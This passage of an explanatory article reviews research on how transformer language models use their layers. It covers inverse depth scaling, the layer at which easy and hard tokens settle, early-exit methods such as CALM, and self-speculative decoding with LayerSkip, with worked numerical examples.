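| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers produced only six more effective layers and a small improvement in perplexity. These counts are approximate, because the paper's text gives a lower share of effective layers for the 12-layer model, 75%. Muhtar and colleagues see this as evidence for the curse of depth, but the same pattern would appear if a model spread a fixed amount of work over more layers. Each layer would then do less, and more of them would fall below the fixed 10% threshold.

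### Averaging out errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give a more specific account of what all these small steps do. They propose that a model's loss is a sum of four terms:

loss = a/width^p + b/depth^q + c/data^r + irreducible loss

They fitted this formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in many sizes. The exponent for depth, q, was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1. If q is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the depth term is 0.10 at 32 layers, it is 0.05 at 64 and 0.025 at 128, so each doubling reduces it by half as much as the one before.

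The exponent for width was also close to 1. A model's parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so under this formula it is best to increase depth and width together. Both terms then fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count, an exponent of about 1/3, which is close to the 0.34 that the original Chinchilla study found for model size.

Averaging would produce an exponent of 1. Suppose many layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors of typical size 1. The average of 16 estimates has a typical error of 1/4, and the average of 64 has a typical error of 1/8. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/16 with 16 estimates and 1/64 with 64. Deleting one such layer does little harm, as in the earlier example of ten neurons that all promote "Paris".

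Measurements of Pythia models fit this account. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turn the residual stream by close to 90 degrees, while most of the middle layers turn it by similar, much smaller angles. This was true for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions the researchers checked were first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the stream less on average, with the angle shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

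Under the square-root rule, the average relative change per layer falls with the square root of a model's depth, so a model with four times as many layers would make changes half as large on average. In the Pythia models, the changes were closer to a quarter as large, so the growing stream alone doesn't explain the small steps, though Pythia models of different depths also differ in width.

Small steps could instead follow a smooth path, with each layer carrying out the next part of a continuous transformation. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small residual networks to imitate a random 128-layer network. When all the target's layers had the same weights, its stream followed a smooth path, and the loss of a fully trained imitator fell in inverse proportion to the cube of the imitator's depth. When each layer had its own random weights, the loss fell in inverse proportion to depth.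 Consecutive updates in this second case were almost at right angles, as they are in language models, whereas updates along a smooth path would be similar.

The exponent alone is weak evidence, because models trained to imitate the smooth network also had an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. The angles between updates make averaging more likely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive the loss formula from first principles and that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

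Layers may average out errors within a group while different groups handle different steps, which would fit the staged accounts of inference. When Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found two groups of important layers. The earlier group seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one seemed to extract the city.

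Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, examined why averaging might arise. They trained simplified transformers to find the two examples in a prompt most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary softmax attention, which can focus on a few relevant tokens, the loss of an L-layer model followed

loss = C + (A − C)/L

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the error that the layers share. If A is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with 4 layers, 0.125 with 16 and 0.106 with 64. No number of layers can bring it below 0.1, because averaging can't cancel an error that every layer makes. With linear attention, which can't select tokens in this way, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers.

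However, every layer in the main experiment received the same fixed context, and the output was effectively an average of the layers' separate predictions. Because no layer could build on earlier layers' results, the experiment shows how averaging can reduce the loss, but not whether a model that could do either would average. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in versions closer to a standard transformer.

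### Architecture or training objective

Csordás and colleagues tested whether changing what a model learns to predict affects how it uses its layers, which it wouldn't if Pre-LN were the whole cause. They used a standard transformer and MoEUT, each with 244 million parameters. MoEUT runs the same layers repeatedly, so a skill learned for one depth is also available at others. They trained each design on arithmetic problems twice, once to predict both the question and the answer and once to predict only the answer. The numbers in a question are largely unpredictable, so learning to predict them may use up layers that could otherwise work on the solution.

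One experiment tested how many layers a model used by replacing the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average after a chosen layer. If this changed the answer, the model was still using that token's information above that layer. Both designs used more of their layers when they didn't have to predict the question, but MoEUT also used much of its depth when it had to.

The table gives accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

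| Design | Learned question and answer | Learned answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

When the models learned to predict the question, MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer but scored lower. Its late layers were more active, but there was no sign that they were more useful. When the models learned to predict only the answer, MoEUT also used more layers and was much more accurate, so its late layers probably were more useful. The effects of the objective and the architecture therefore depend on each other. The evidence on depth is preliminary because the researchers judged how many layers the models used by inspecting four problems by hand.

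Changing the objective later seems to do much less. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on similar arithmetic, and a summary measure of late-layer influence rose considerably. But here, too, the late layers didn't clearly become more useful. In individual problems, the model still stopped using most tokens at about the same layer as before, and training only on the answers didn't help.

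### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues kept the final architecture, data and objective the same and changed only how the model reached its full depth. Using MIDAS, they began with a 4-layer model and repeatedly inserted a copy of its middle four layers until it had 24. The copies started out identical and diverged as training continued. LIDAS, their own variant, copies layers from the exact middle of the stack. The model had all 24 layers for only about 40% of the training steps, so training used about 77% of the usual computation.

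The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The reasoning tasks are artificial, such as copying random words or looking up the value of a variable. The last column compares each model's use of its late layers with the ordinary model's.

| Model | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning tasks | Use of late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | – |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | Lower |
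| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | Higher |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | Higher |

On one of the variable tasks, tuned-lens predictions from the ordinary model reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while accuracy in the grown models kept rising until the last layer. Together with the grown models' better scores on maths and reasoning, this suggests that their late layers had become more useful for those tasks. The later rise alone wouldn't show this, because the answer could also become readable later if the early layers were doing less. The grown models weren't noticeably better at predicting ordinary text, since the loss barely changed.

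The link between late layers and reasoning is still uncertain. LayerNorm Scaling moved computation to earlier layers, yet it raised scores on the reasoning tasks more than MIDAS did. Results were also less consistent in the 360-million-parameter models, where MIDAS scored below the ordinary model on these tasks with one random seed and above it with another.

The grown models also organized their layers differently. Swapping whole blocks of up to four middle layers did relatively little harm, but reversing four consecutive layers did much more. Within each block, the third layer depended strongly on the output of almost all the layers before it. These layers were building on one another's results, which simple averaging wouldn't require. The grown models had the same normalization and objective as the ordinary model, so neither can be enough on its own to prevent a transformer from using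 its later layers this way.

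## Do harder tokens and problems use more layers?

Tokens that are easy to predict usually become the model's top prediction in earlier layers than hard ones do. Whether harder problems make a model use more of its layers is much less clear. Two studies of large open models found almost no such effect, and a third, which used simpler puzzles, found a limited one. An answer that appears early may have been easy to guess, so the layer where it appears is weak evidence of how much computation it needed.

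### Small words come first

Gupta and colleagues sorted predictions by part of speech. For each type of word, they gave a model 100,000 text openings, noted its final prediction, and used the tuned lens to find the first layer where that token ranked first. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached first place at around layer 5 on average, and prepositions and punctuation were also early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The results were similar for the layer from which the token stayed in first place.

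Common words tend to reach first place earlier because they make up most of the tuned lens's guesses in early layers. Suppose a lens shows "the" at every position up to layer 19, and the model works out every prediction at layer 20. Wherever the final prediction is "the", the lens will show it from layer 1, and everywhere else the right token will appear at layer 20. If half of all determiners are "the", determiners will average about layer 10, even though every token needed the same computation. Using the last layer at which a token takes first place doesn't remove this bias, because a default guess that happens to be right never loses first place.

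Default guesses are less likely to explain the results on factual questions. Gupta and colleagues also tested questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts, and some of the answers were several tokens long. For "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to produce "New York City" one token at a time. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. One-token answers became the top prediction at around layer 15. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is hard because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer.

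These averages include only tokens that the model predicted correctly, so they cover different facts, with 409 first tokens and 924 third tokens. Many of the third tokens evidently come from answers whose first token the model would have gotten wrong. This makes the gap more convincing, because the first tokens come from the facts the model recalled best and still appeared latest. But "City" is also easy to predict after "New York", even without any information about the statue.

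### Finding the options before choosing one

On multiple-choice questions, identifying the valid options seems easier for models than choosing among them. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a new question, and tracked the average rank of each possible answer. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and later layers reordered them. On MMLU's exam questions, the top-ranked letter kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" had the best average rank until the last layer.

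They checked this without a lens by moving vectors between tasks. They ran Pythia 6.9B on a film review, copied the residual stream at the position where the answer was due, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. After a point near the middle, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the four answer letters as the top four tokens.

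The experiment is good evidence that the model has settled on the type of answer by then. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses the specific answer later, because the copied vector might already contain the verdict on the review. Checking the verdict's accuracy would help. After the copy, attention can read only the exam question, so if the model does choose later, its verdict should be no more accurate than a guess.

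### Examples that the model learned late

Prediction depth could also serve as a measure of difficulty. Belrose and colleagues compared each question's prediction depth in the finished Pythia 12B with the point in training after which the model's top answer to that question no longer changed. They located that point using 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two measures.

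| Task | What the model has to judge | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Which action makes physical sense | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy | Science questions | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.530 | 0.505 |
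| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | Logic problems | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 0.156 | 0.347 |

With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task, though weak on RTE. The logit lens gave negative correlations on two tasks, so the result depends partly on which lens is used.

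Both measures record when an answer stops changing, whether or not it is right. On LogiQA, the model's accuracy was 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the correlation was about 0.5. A bias such as favouring one option could produce this correlation if it formed early in training and also appeared in early layers. So the correlation may partly reflect how strongly the model prefers an answer.

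Strong evidence for an answer can also make a prediction settle early without reducing the computation behind it. Suppose a wrong answer starts 3.5 points ahead of the right one, and each of 20 layers raises the right answer's score. On an easy question, each layer adds 1 point, so the right answer takes the lead at the fourth layer. On a hard question, each layer adds 0.25 points, so it takes the lead at the fifteenth. All 20 layers do the same kind of work on both questions, and the easy one settles earlier because its evidence is stronger.

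### Words that are equally predictable

One way to reduce this problem is to compare words that end up with similar probabilities. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, did this with ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They used the tuned lens to read the surprisal of the actual next word after every layer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a lower value means a more expected word. They then calculated a "resolution depth", the average position in the stack of the changes in surprisal, with larger changes counting for more:

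D = (the sum, over all layers, of position × size of change) / (the sum of the sizes)

Positions run from 0 to 1, so in a four-layer model the middles of the layers are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose one word's surprisal starts at 10 and is 4, 3, 2 and 2 after each successive layer, while another's starts at 10 and is 10, 9, 8 and 2. Both end at 2, but D is 0.22 for the first word and 0.78 for the second.

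Among words with similar final surprisal, those with a high D tended to be shorter and more common. They were also slightly more likely to be function words such as "and" or "in" (a median of 55%, compared with 50% among words with a low D). Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern. This contrast suggests that small words usually appear in early layers because they are easy to predict. However, D follows the word that actually comes next, while Gupta and colleagues followed the model's top guess.

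Riccio and Maturo also tested whether D is related to human reading effort. Across eight sets of English reading data, people read high-D words, and the words just after them, slightly more slowly than equally surprising words with lower D. For GPT-2 models on a set of newspaper articles, reading time for the word itself was 0.6 to 1.3% longer for each standard deviation increase in D. The effect varied widely between datasets, and for GPT-2 and Pythia it depended on one dataset each. Prediction depth did not improve forecasts of reading time, so it may be a poor measure of reading difficulty.

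### Little change on harder problems

Csordás and colleagues tested whether whole problems use later layers when they are harder. When each step of a problem builds on the one before, a transformer has to carry out the later steps in later layers, so they expected the important computation to shift to later layers as problems got harder.

#### The depth score

To measure this, they skipped each layer l and recorded e(l), the average change in what later layers wrote at later positions. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by this importance:

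d = (the sum of l × e(l)) / (the sum of e(l))

In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10, or 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10, or 3.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the score was about the same at every difficulty level of the maths problems in the MATH dataset, and for MQuAKE questions it was about the same however many facts had to be linked. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

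The score also leaves out much of what late layers do, because it counts only effects on later positions, which late layers in Llama models barely affect. If a model relied more on layer 70 to predict the current token in a hard problem, the score would hardly change.

#### Residual erasure

The other main test, residual erasure, replaces one token's vector with an average after a chosen layer to show how late in the network the model still depends on that token. Csordás and colleagues also used this test on their small arithmetic models.

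In the Llama models, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model. If the models solved these problems one step at a time, the numbers used in later steps should have mattered until later layers. The result was less clear for a question that linked two facts, but there was still no sign that the second half of the layers did useful work on the prompt's tokens. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but that number also appeared to be fixed.

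Erasing a token at different layers shows when other positions stop using information from it. By the middle layers, the answer's position may already contain all the needed information. Erasing the question's numbers after that would have no effect, even if the calculation continued at the answer's position for many more layers.

#### From everyday text to contest maths

Hu and colleagues measured effective depth on three tasks of increasing difficulty: choosing plausible endings in HellaSwag, solving grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, and solving contest problems in AIME 2024. They tested 12 Qwen2.5 models, with three differently trained versions at each of four sizes. The table compares the easiest and hardest tasks under the three rules they used to locate effective depth.

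| Rule | Later on AIME | Same layer | Earlier on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 7 models | 5 models | 0 models |
| KL below half its maximum | 6 models | 3 models | 3 models |
| Top-5 overlap above 0.3 | 1 model | 7 models | 4 models |

No model's effective depth changed by more than four layers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't adapt their depth to a task's difficulty. Under the cosine rule, effective depth does increase slightly, by just under two layers on average. But models of the same size are closely related, so the seven increases aren't independent results. The tasks also differ in subject and format, which could hide a small effect of difficulty or make one appear where there is none.

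### Family-relation puzzles

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports a more controlled test. Each short story states a chain of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model must then complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token, here "daughter". The number of relations, or hops, sets the difficulty. The researchers tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length from 2 to 10 hops.

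In every model, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In four larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

#### Following one relation through the layers

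A second test tracked how information moves from the story to the answer. Suppose a story contains only brothers and sisters, and the answer is "brother". Changing one "brother" in the middle of the chain to "father" makes the answer "uncle". The researchers ran both versions, then copied a single vector from the original run into the altered one and measured how much of the original answer returned:

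recovery = (lead after copying − lead in altered story) / (lead in original story − lead in altered story)

The lead is the score of "brother" minus the score of "uncle". If it is 4 in the original story, −2 in the altered story and 1 after copying, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Copying the vector at the changed word works only while that word's information is still mostly there, and copying at the final position works only after the information has arrived. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations.

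Pretrained models therefore seem to handle longer chains partly by starting in earlier layers. Measuring only whether activity increases in late layers would miss this. The evidence is limited because each setting used at most 30 stories and longer chains also mean longer texts.

#### After training on the puzzles

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. LoRA trained only small matrices added to the attention modules, while full fine-tuning changed every weight. All the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training.

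With LoRA, the answer became readable at about the same depth for every chain length. With full fine-tuning, it appeared later for longer chains, especially in larger models. The copying test showed more adaptation to chain length in both groups of models, which started mixing information earlier and finished later on longer chains. The fully fine-tuned models used many more of their layers for this mixing than the LoRA models did.

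After full fine-tuning, the models completely lost their general ability to predict text, and they did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which the LoRA models still solved. The paper suggests that the fully fine-tuned models had used all their depth on the training problems and had none left for longer ones. Overfitting to 1,000 stories seen 20 times each could also explain the failure.

Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't always change a model this much. It didn't in the arithmetic experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, but there Csordás and colleagues used a learning rate (the setting for the size of each training update) a tenth of the one used for the family puzzles, which may have preserved more of the original computation. When they trained small models on arithmetic from scratch, later steps did use more layers. A transformer can evidently learn to adjust how many layers it uses, even if it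 mostly doesn't learn this from ordinary language training.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which individual tokens appeared, while Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of written solutions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* argues that this averaging and a loose definition of difficulty may have hidden an effect.

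*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that harder tokens use more layers. It plots the layer at which each token's prediction settled as gpt-oss-120B wrote an answer to a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, "13", settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it.

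An average can hide differences like these. If a 200-token solution contains 10 difficult tokens that each settle eight layers later than the others, they raise the average by 0.4 layers. A solution of the same length to a harder problem, with 20 such tokens, raises it by 0.8. The extra 0.4 layers would be hard to detect in measures that often vary by two or three layers between tasks.

A hard problem may also just need a longer written solution, so the model runs the same layers more times, even though no single step is harder than usual.

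Chen and colleagues also found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model settings and tests, though it was negative in two, and each correlation was computed from only five groups of responses. This doesn't show that harder problems use more layers, because the groups apparently mixed responses to different questions, and models answer easy questions correctly more often.

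Averaging can't explain every negative result, because the residual erasure experiments tested individual problems and answers to MQuAKE questions are usually only a few tokens long. A more likely limitation of those tests is that their methods mainly track information passing between positions and can miss computation at the position where the model must produce the answer. The evidence best supports the view that predictable tokens settle earlier and that some larger pretrained models use slightly more layers for harder problems.

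### Separating easy guesses from short computations

None of these experiments fully separates a token that is easy to guess from one that needs less computation. Riccio and Maturo call for experiments that vary the computation while keeping the final probability fixed. This requires problems whose solutions take a known number of steps.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves that within a certain class of transformers, deeper models can express computations that shallower ones can't. It also predicts how many layers some tasks require. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers with one to eight layers on a task equivalent to combining a series of shuffles of five objects. Deeper models could handle longer series, roughly as theory predicted.

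A suitable experiment could train a model on shuffling problems that vary in two ways. Some would require combining two shuffles and others eight, with shuffles that change nothing added to make all the texts equally long. One result would be the answer to half of all the problems, while the others would be rare. The training data would give the correct result 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so a model that solved the problems would always end up about 90% confident. The two explanations predict different settling points:

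| Shuffles to combine | Correct result | If only guessing matters | If only computation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Common | Early | Early |
| Two | Rare | Late | Early |
| Eight | Common | Early | Late |
| Eight | Rare | Late | Late |

Late settling still wouldn't prove that a problem needs many layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found that transformers with at least a minimum number of layers, trained on the same artificial data, tend to spread the same computation over however many layers they have. The experiment would therefore also need models of several depths, to find the shallowest one that reaches 90% confidence on each type of problem. A shallow model that guessed the common result would be only about 50% confident, so the 90% threshold would distinguish a lucky guess from a solution.

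## Can a model stop computing once its prediction has settled?

A model can sometimes stop early, but one that wasn't trained to do so can rarely stop without changing its output. The fraction of time saved is also usually much smaller than the fraction of layers skipped.

Suppose half the tokens leave a 32-layer model after layer 16 and the rest go through all 32 layers. The average is then 24 layers per token, so the model does a quarter less layer computation, before any overheads. That would make it at most 1.33 times as fast.

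A token's prediction depth is known only after the last layer has run, so early exit needs an exit rule to decide when to stop. The rule uses the model's confidence so far to guess whether the remaining layers would change the answer. Stopping before the prediction depth can still give the right token. In the "Paris" example, stopping after layer 5 would give the right token, but stopping after layer 6 would give "located".

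In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) traced Llama 1 7B's top guess at each layer as it completed a short program. For one token, "range" was the top guess as early as layer 7, lost its place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers, even though a programmer would find it obvious. Tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that added no computation would have saved only a little over a quarter of the total.

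### Confidence as an exit rule

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues developed an early-exit method called CALM (*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, 2022). They used a version of Google's T5 with an encoder that reads the input and an 8-layer decoder that writes the output. Only the decoder exits early. They trained the decoder with a loss at every layer, weighted towards the later ones, so that predictions could be read from its early layers too.

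They compared three confidence signals:

- **Softmax response** is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If "Paris" has 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.25, the score is 0.30.
- **Hidden-state saturation** is the cosine similarity between the vectors from two successive layers.
- **An exit classifier** estimates from a layer's vector whether its top guess matches the final one. The researchers trained it afterwards, with the rest of the model frozen.

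A token leaves at the first layer where its score reaches a threshold. A wrong token near the start of a text does more damage, because everything after it builds on the mistake. Schuster and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall as the text gets longer:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

Here λ is the base threshold, N is the maximum length and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ at 0.8 and τ at 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 to about 0.72.

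#### Calibrating the threshold

To choose λ, they first set a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text. They could also set it for the loss of quality measured against reference answers. They then started from a strict threshold, lowered it step by step on a set of calibration prompts, and stopped when they could no longer be confident of staying within the tolerance. A simple version of the test calculates

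p = e^(−2n(δ − E)²)

where n is the number of prompts and E is the measured average difference, provided E is below δ. A threshold passes if p is at most 0.05. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured difference of 0.05 gives p = 0.007 and passes. A difference of 0.08 gives p = 0.45 and fails, even though it is below the tolerance, because chance could easily explain the good result.

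This procedure keeps the average difference within the tolerance with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to new prompts of the same kind as the calibration prompts, but it doesn't limit the difference for any individual answer.

#### Measured savings

The table shows results for the softmax response when the output had to stay close to the full model's. The speed-ups for the whole model are estimated from tests on Google's TPU chips.

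| Task | Layers used, δ = 0.1 | Speed-up | Layers used, δ = 0.25 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 5.73 of 8 | 1.41 | 2.62 of 8 | 2.57 |
| Translating English to French | 3.35 of 8 | 2.01 | 1.76 of 8 | 2.83 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63 | 1.03 of 8 | 1.88 |

Using fewer layers didn't always reduce the arithmetic. On summaries at the stricter tolerance, the softmax response more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic because it required scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer. Generation could still be faster, since the next layer can start while the check is running. The classifier used 7.16 layers on average on the same task, but it required so little computation that it gave almost the same speed-up, 1.42.

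Hidden-state saturation did poorly on summarization, using nearly all 8 layers at that tolerance. A layer can change the top prediction while barely changing the hidden state's direction, as the earlier comparison of cosine and lens measures showed.

Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle that was given the model's final prediction and stopped at the first layer whose top prediction matched it. It used only 1.2 to 1.5 layers on average, with almost no loss of quality. This result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because T5's encoder had already processed the whole input and every decoder layer had been trained to predict the next token. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, a third of the predictions required every layer.

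### Missing keys and values

An early exit also leaves later tokens without some of the vectors they need. At each layer, attention converts every earlier token's vector into a key and a value. The better the current token's query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value attention copies. The model caches keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If a token exits a 32-layer model after layer 16, the cache has no entries for it at layers 17 to 32.

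CALM fills in the missing keys and values by copying the token's last vector up to all the skipped layers. Each skipped layer then uses its own weights to turn that vector into a key and a value. This takes much less computation than running the layers in full, and the model can do it for all of them at once. In a summarization test with the oracle, this method had a quality score of 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the finished keys and values from the exit layer instead reduced the score to 23.02, presumably because each layer's queries work only with keys made by the same layer.

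*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) instead proposes running the skipped layers later, for several tokens in parallel. The cache then holds the real entries, but the model has to do some of the arithmetic it had skipped.

### Why batches lose most of the saving

Servers usually generate text for many users at once, and a batch has to keep running until the token that needs the most layers has finished. Suppose again that each token has a 50% chance of leaving after layer 16. In a batch of four, the chance that all four leave there is only 1 in 16, so the average pass runs 31 layers and the saving shrinks from 25% to about 3%. In a batch of 32, the saving is practically zero.

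A server could remove the finished tokens and continue with a smaller batch, but this may save little time. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that reading weights from memory often limits the speed of large models more than arithmetic does. If even one token continues to layer 32, the hardware has to read the weights of all 32 layers.

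### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Speculative decoding exploits this memory bottleneck. A fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. The full model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can process tokens it already has in parallel, reading its weights only once.

LayerSkip uses the model's own early layers for the draft, which is why Elhoushi and colleagues call the method self-speculative decoding. It repeats three steps:

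1. Run the first few layers, apply the unembedding and take the top guess. Repeat this until there are several drafted tokens.
2. Run the remaining layers on all the drafted tokens at once.
3. Keep the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice, and replace that one with the full model's token.

The check reuses the draft's saved results, so the early layers don't run again. In tests on a CPU, this cut the time per token by 5 to 11%. The missing-cache problem also disappears, because every token that stays in the text eventually goes through all the layers.

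#### Training early layers to draft

The early layers of an ordinarily trained model produce poor draft predictions, so Elhoushi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first was layer dropout, which skips layers at random. The chance of skipping rises from zero at the first layer to 10 or 20% at the last, which trains the model to rely less on late layers.

The second was an exit loss, which trains the model to predict the next token from its middle layers, using the same unembedding as the final layer. Applying this loss to every layer at every step slowed training and made the final layer less accurate, so they applied it to a changing selection of layers.

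The table shows what further training with this recipe did to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

| Test | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip | Layer 32, original | Layer 32, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| MMLU exam questions | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| NaturalQuestions (open-ended) | 0.06% | 4.07% | 25.1% | 23.2% |

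The middle layer became far better at predicting text, but it still answered few open-ended questions correctly. Its MMLU score was fairly good even before the extra training, which is another case of multiple-choice scores holding up despite damage that is visible in written answers. The drafts were usable only because the later layers corrected them. When the trained model wrote news summaries using only its first 8 layers, their overlap score with the reference summaries was 0.012, compared with 0.079 for the original model at full depth.

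#### Why checking preserves the output

If the full model always chooses its most likely token, the check accepts a drafted token only when the full model would have chosen it after the same text, so the output is the same as the full model would have produced alone.

Sampling needs a more careful rule, which Leviathan and colleagues provide. Let q be the draft's probability for a token and p the full model's. The rule always accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft set too low, in proportion to the shortfall p − q.

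Suppose the draft assigns probability 0.55 to "Paris" and 0.45 to "located", while the full model assigns 0.80 and 0.20. The draft proposes "Paris" 55% of the time, and the check always accepts it. The draft proposes "located" 45% of the time, and the check accepts it with probability 0.20/0.45, so "located" is the output in 20% of all cases. In the remaining 25%, the check rejects "located" and replaces it with "Paris". The final output is therefore "Paris" 80% of the time and "located" 20%, as in the full model.

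This holds however bad the draft is, since a bad draft only slows generation. But with LayerSkip, the full model has itself had the extra training, which lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by about three points.

#### Calculating the speed-up

Leviathan and colleagues give a formula for the expected speed-up:

speed-up = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

Here α is the chance that the check accepts a drafted token when it has accepted all those before it, γ is the number of drafted tokens, and c is the cost of drafting one token as a share of a full pass. Take α = 0.8, γ = 4 and c = 0.25, as when the draft uses a quarter of the layers. The average number of tokens gained per round is

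1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

The 1 is the token that the full model always produces itself. The round takes four drafts, at 0.25 of a full pass each, plus one full pass, which is equivalent to 2 full passes. The speed-up is therefore 3.36/2, or about 1.7.

If the acceptance rate falls to 0.5, each round produces only 1.94 tokens for the same amount of computation, and drafting makes the model slightly slower. The amount of computation used for drafting matters just as much. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, a small separate draft model that uses 0.05 of a full-model pass per token would make generation 2.8 times as fast.

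The formula also assumes that the hardware can check five positions in the time it takes to process one. A server already busy with a large batch may not have that spare capacity.

#### Results and use in practice

After further training with LayerSkip, Llama 2 7B ran 1.54 to 1.86 times as fast on summaries and programming, and Llama 2 13B ran 1.34 to 1.81 times as fast. Text quality hardly changed. The largest speed-up, 2.16 times, came from a 7-billion-parameter model that Elhoushi and colleagues trained from scratch on only 26 billion tokens.

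Their acceptance rates, such as 69% for the 7B model on news summaries, can't be used directly in the formula. They appear to be the number of accepted tokens divided by all drafted tokens, including those discarded because an earlier one was rejected.

Speculative decoding is faster but doesn't reduce computation, because every token in the final text still goes through all the layers and the work on rejected drafts is wasted. It shows that early layers can often predict the full model's output, but not that the rest of the computation is unnecessary.

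Recent work on practical systems focuses on separate draft models. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a deployment in which a dedicated model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) tests the EAGLE3 drafting method for a shopping assistant. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that speculative decoding with an 80% acceptance rate would increase the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token. None of these papers shows whether any company uses early exit in a commercial product.

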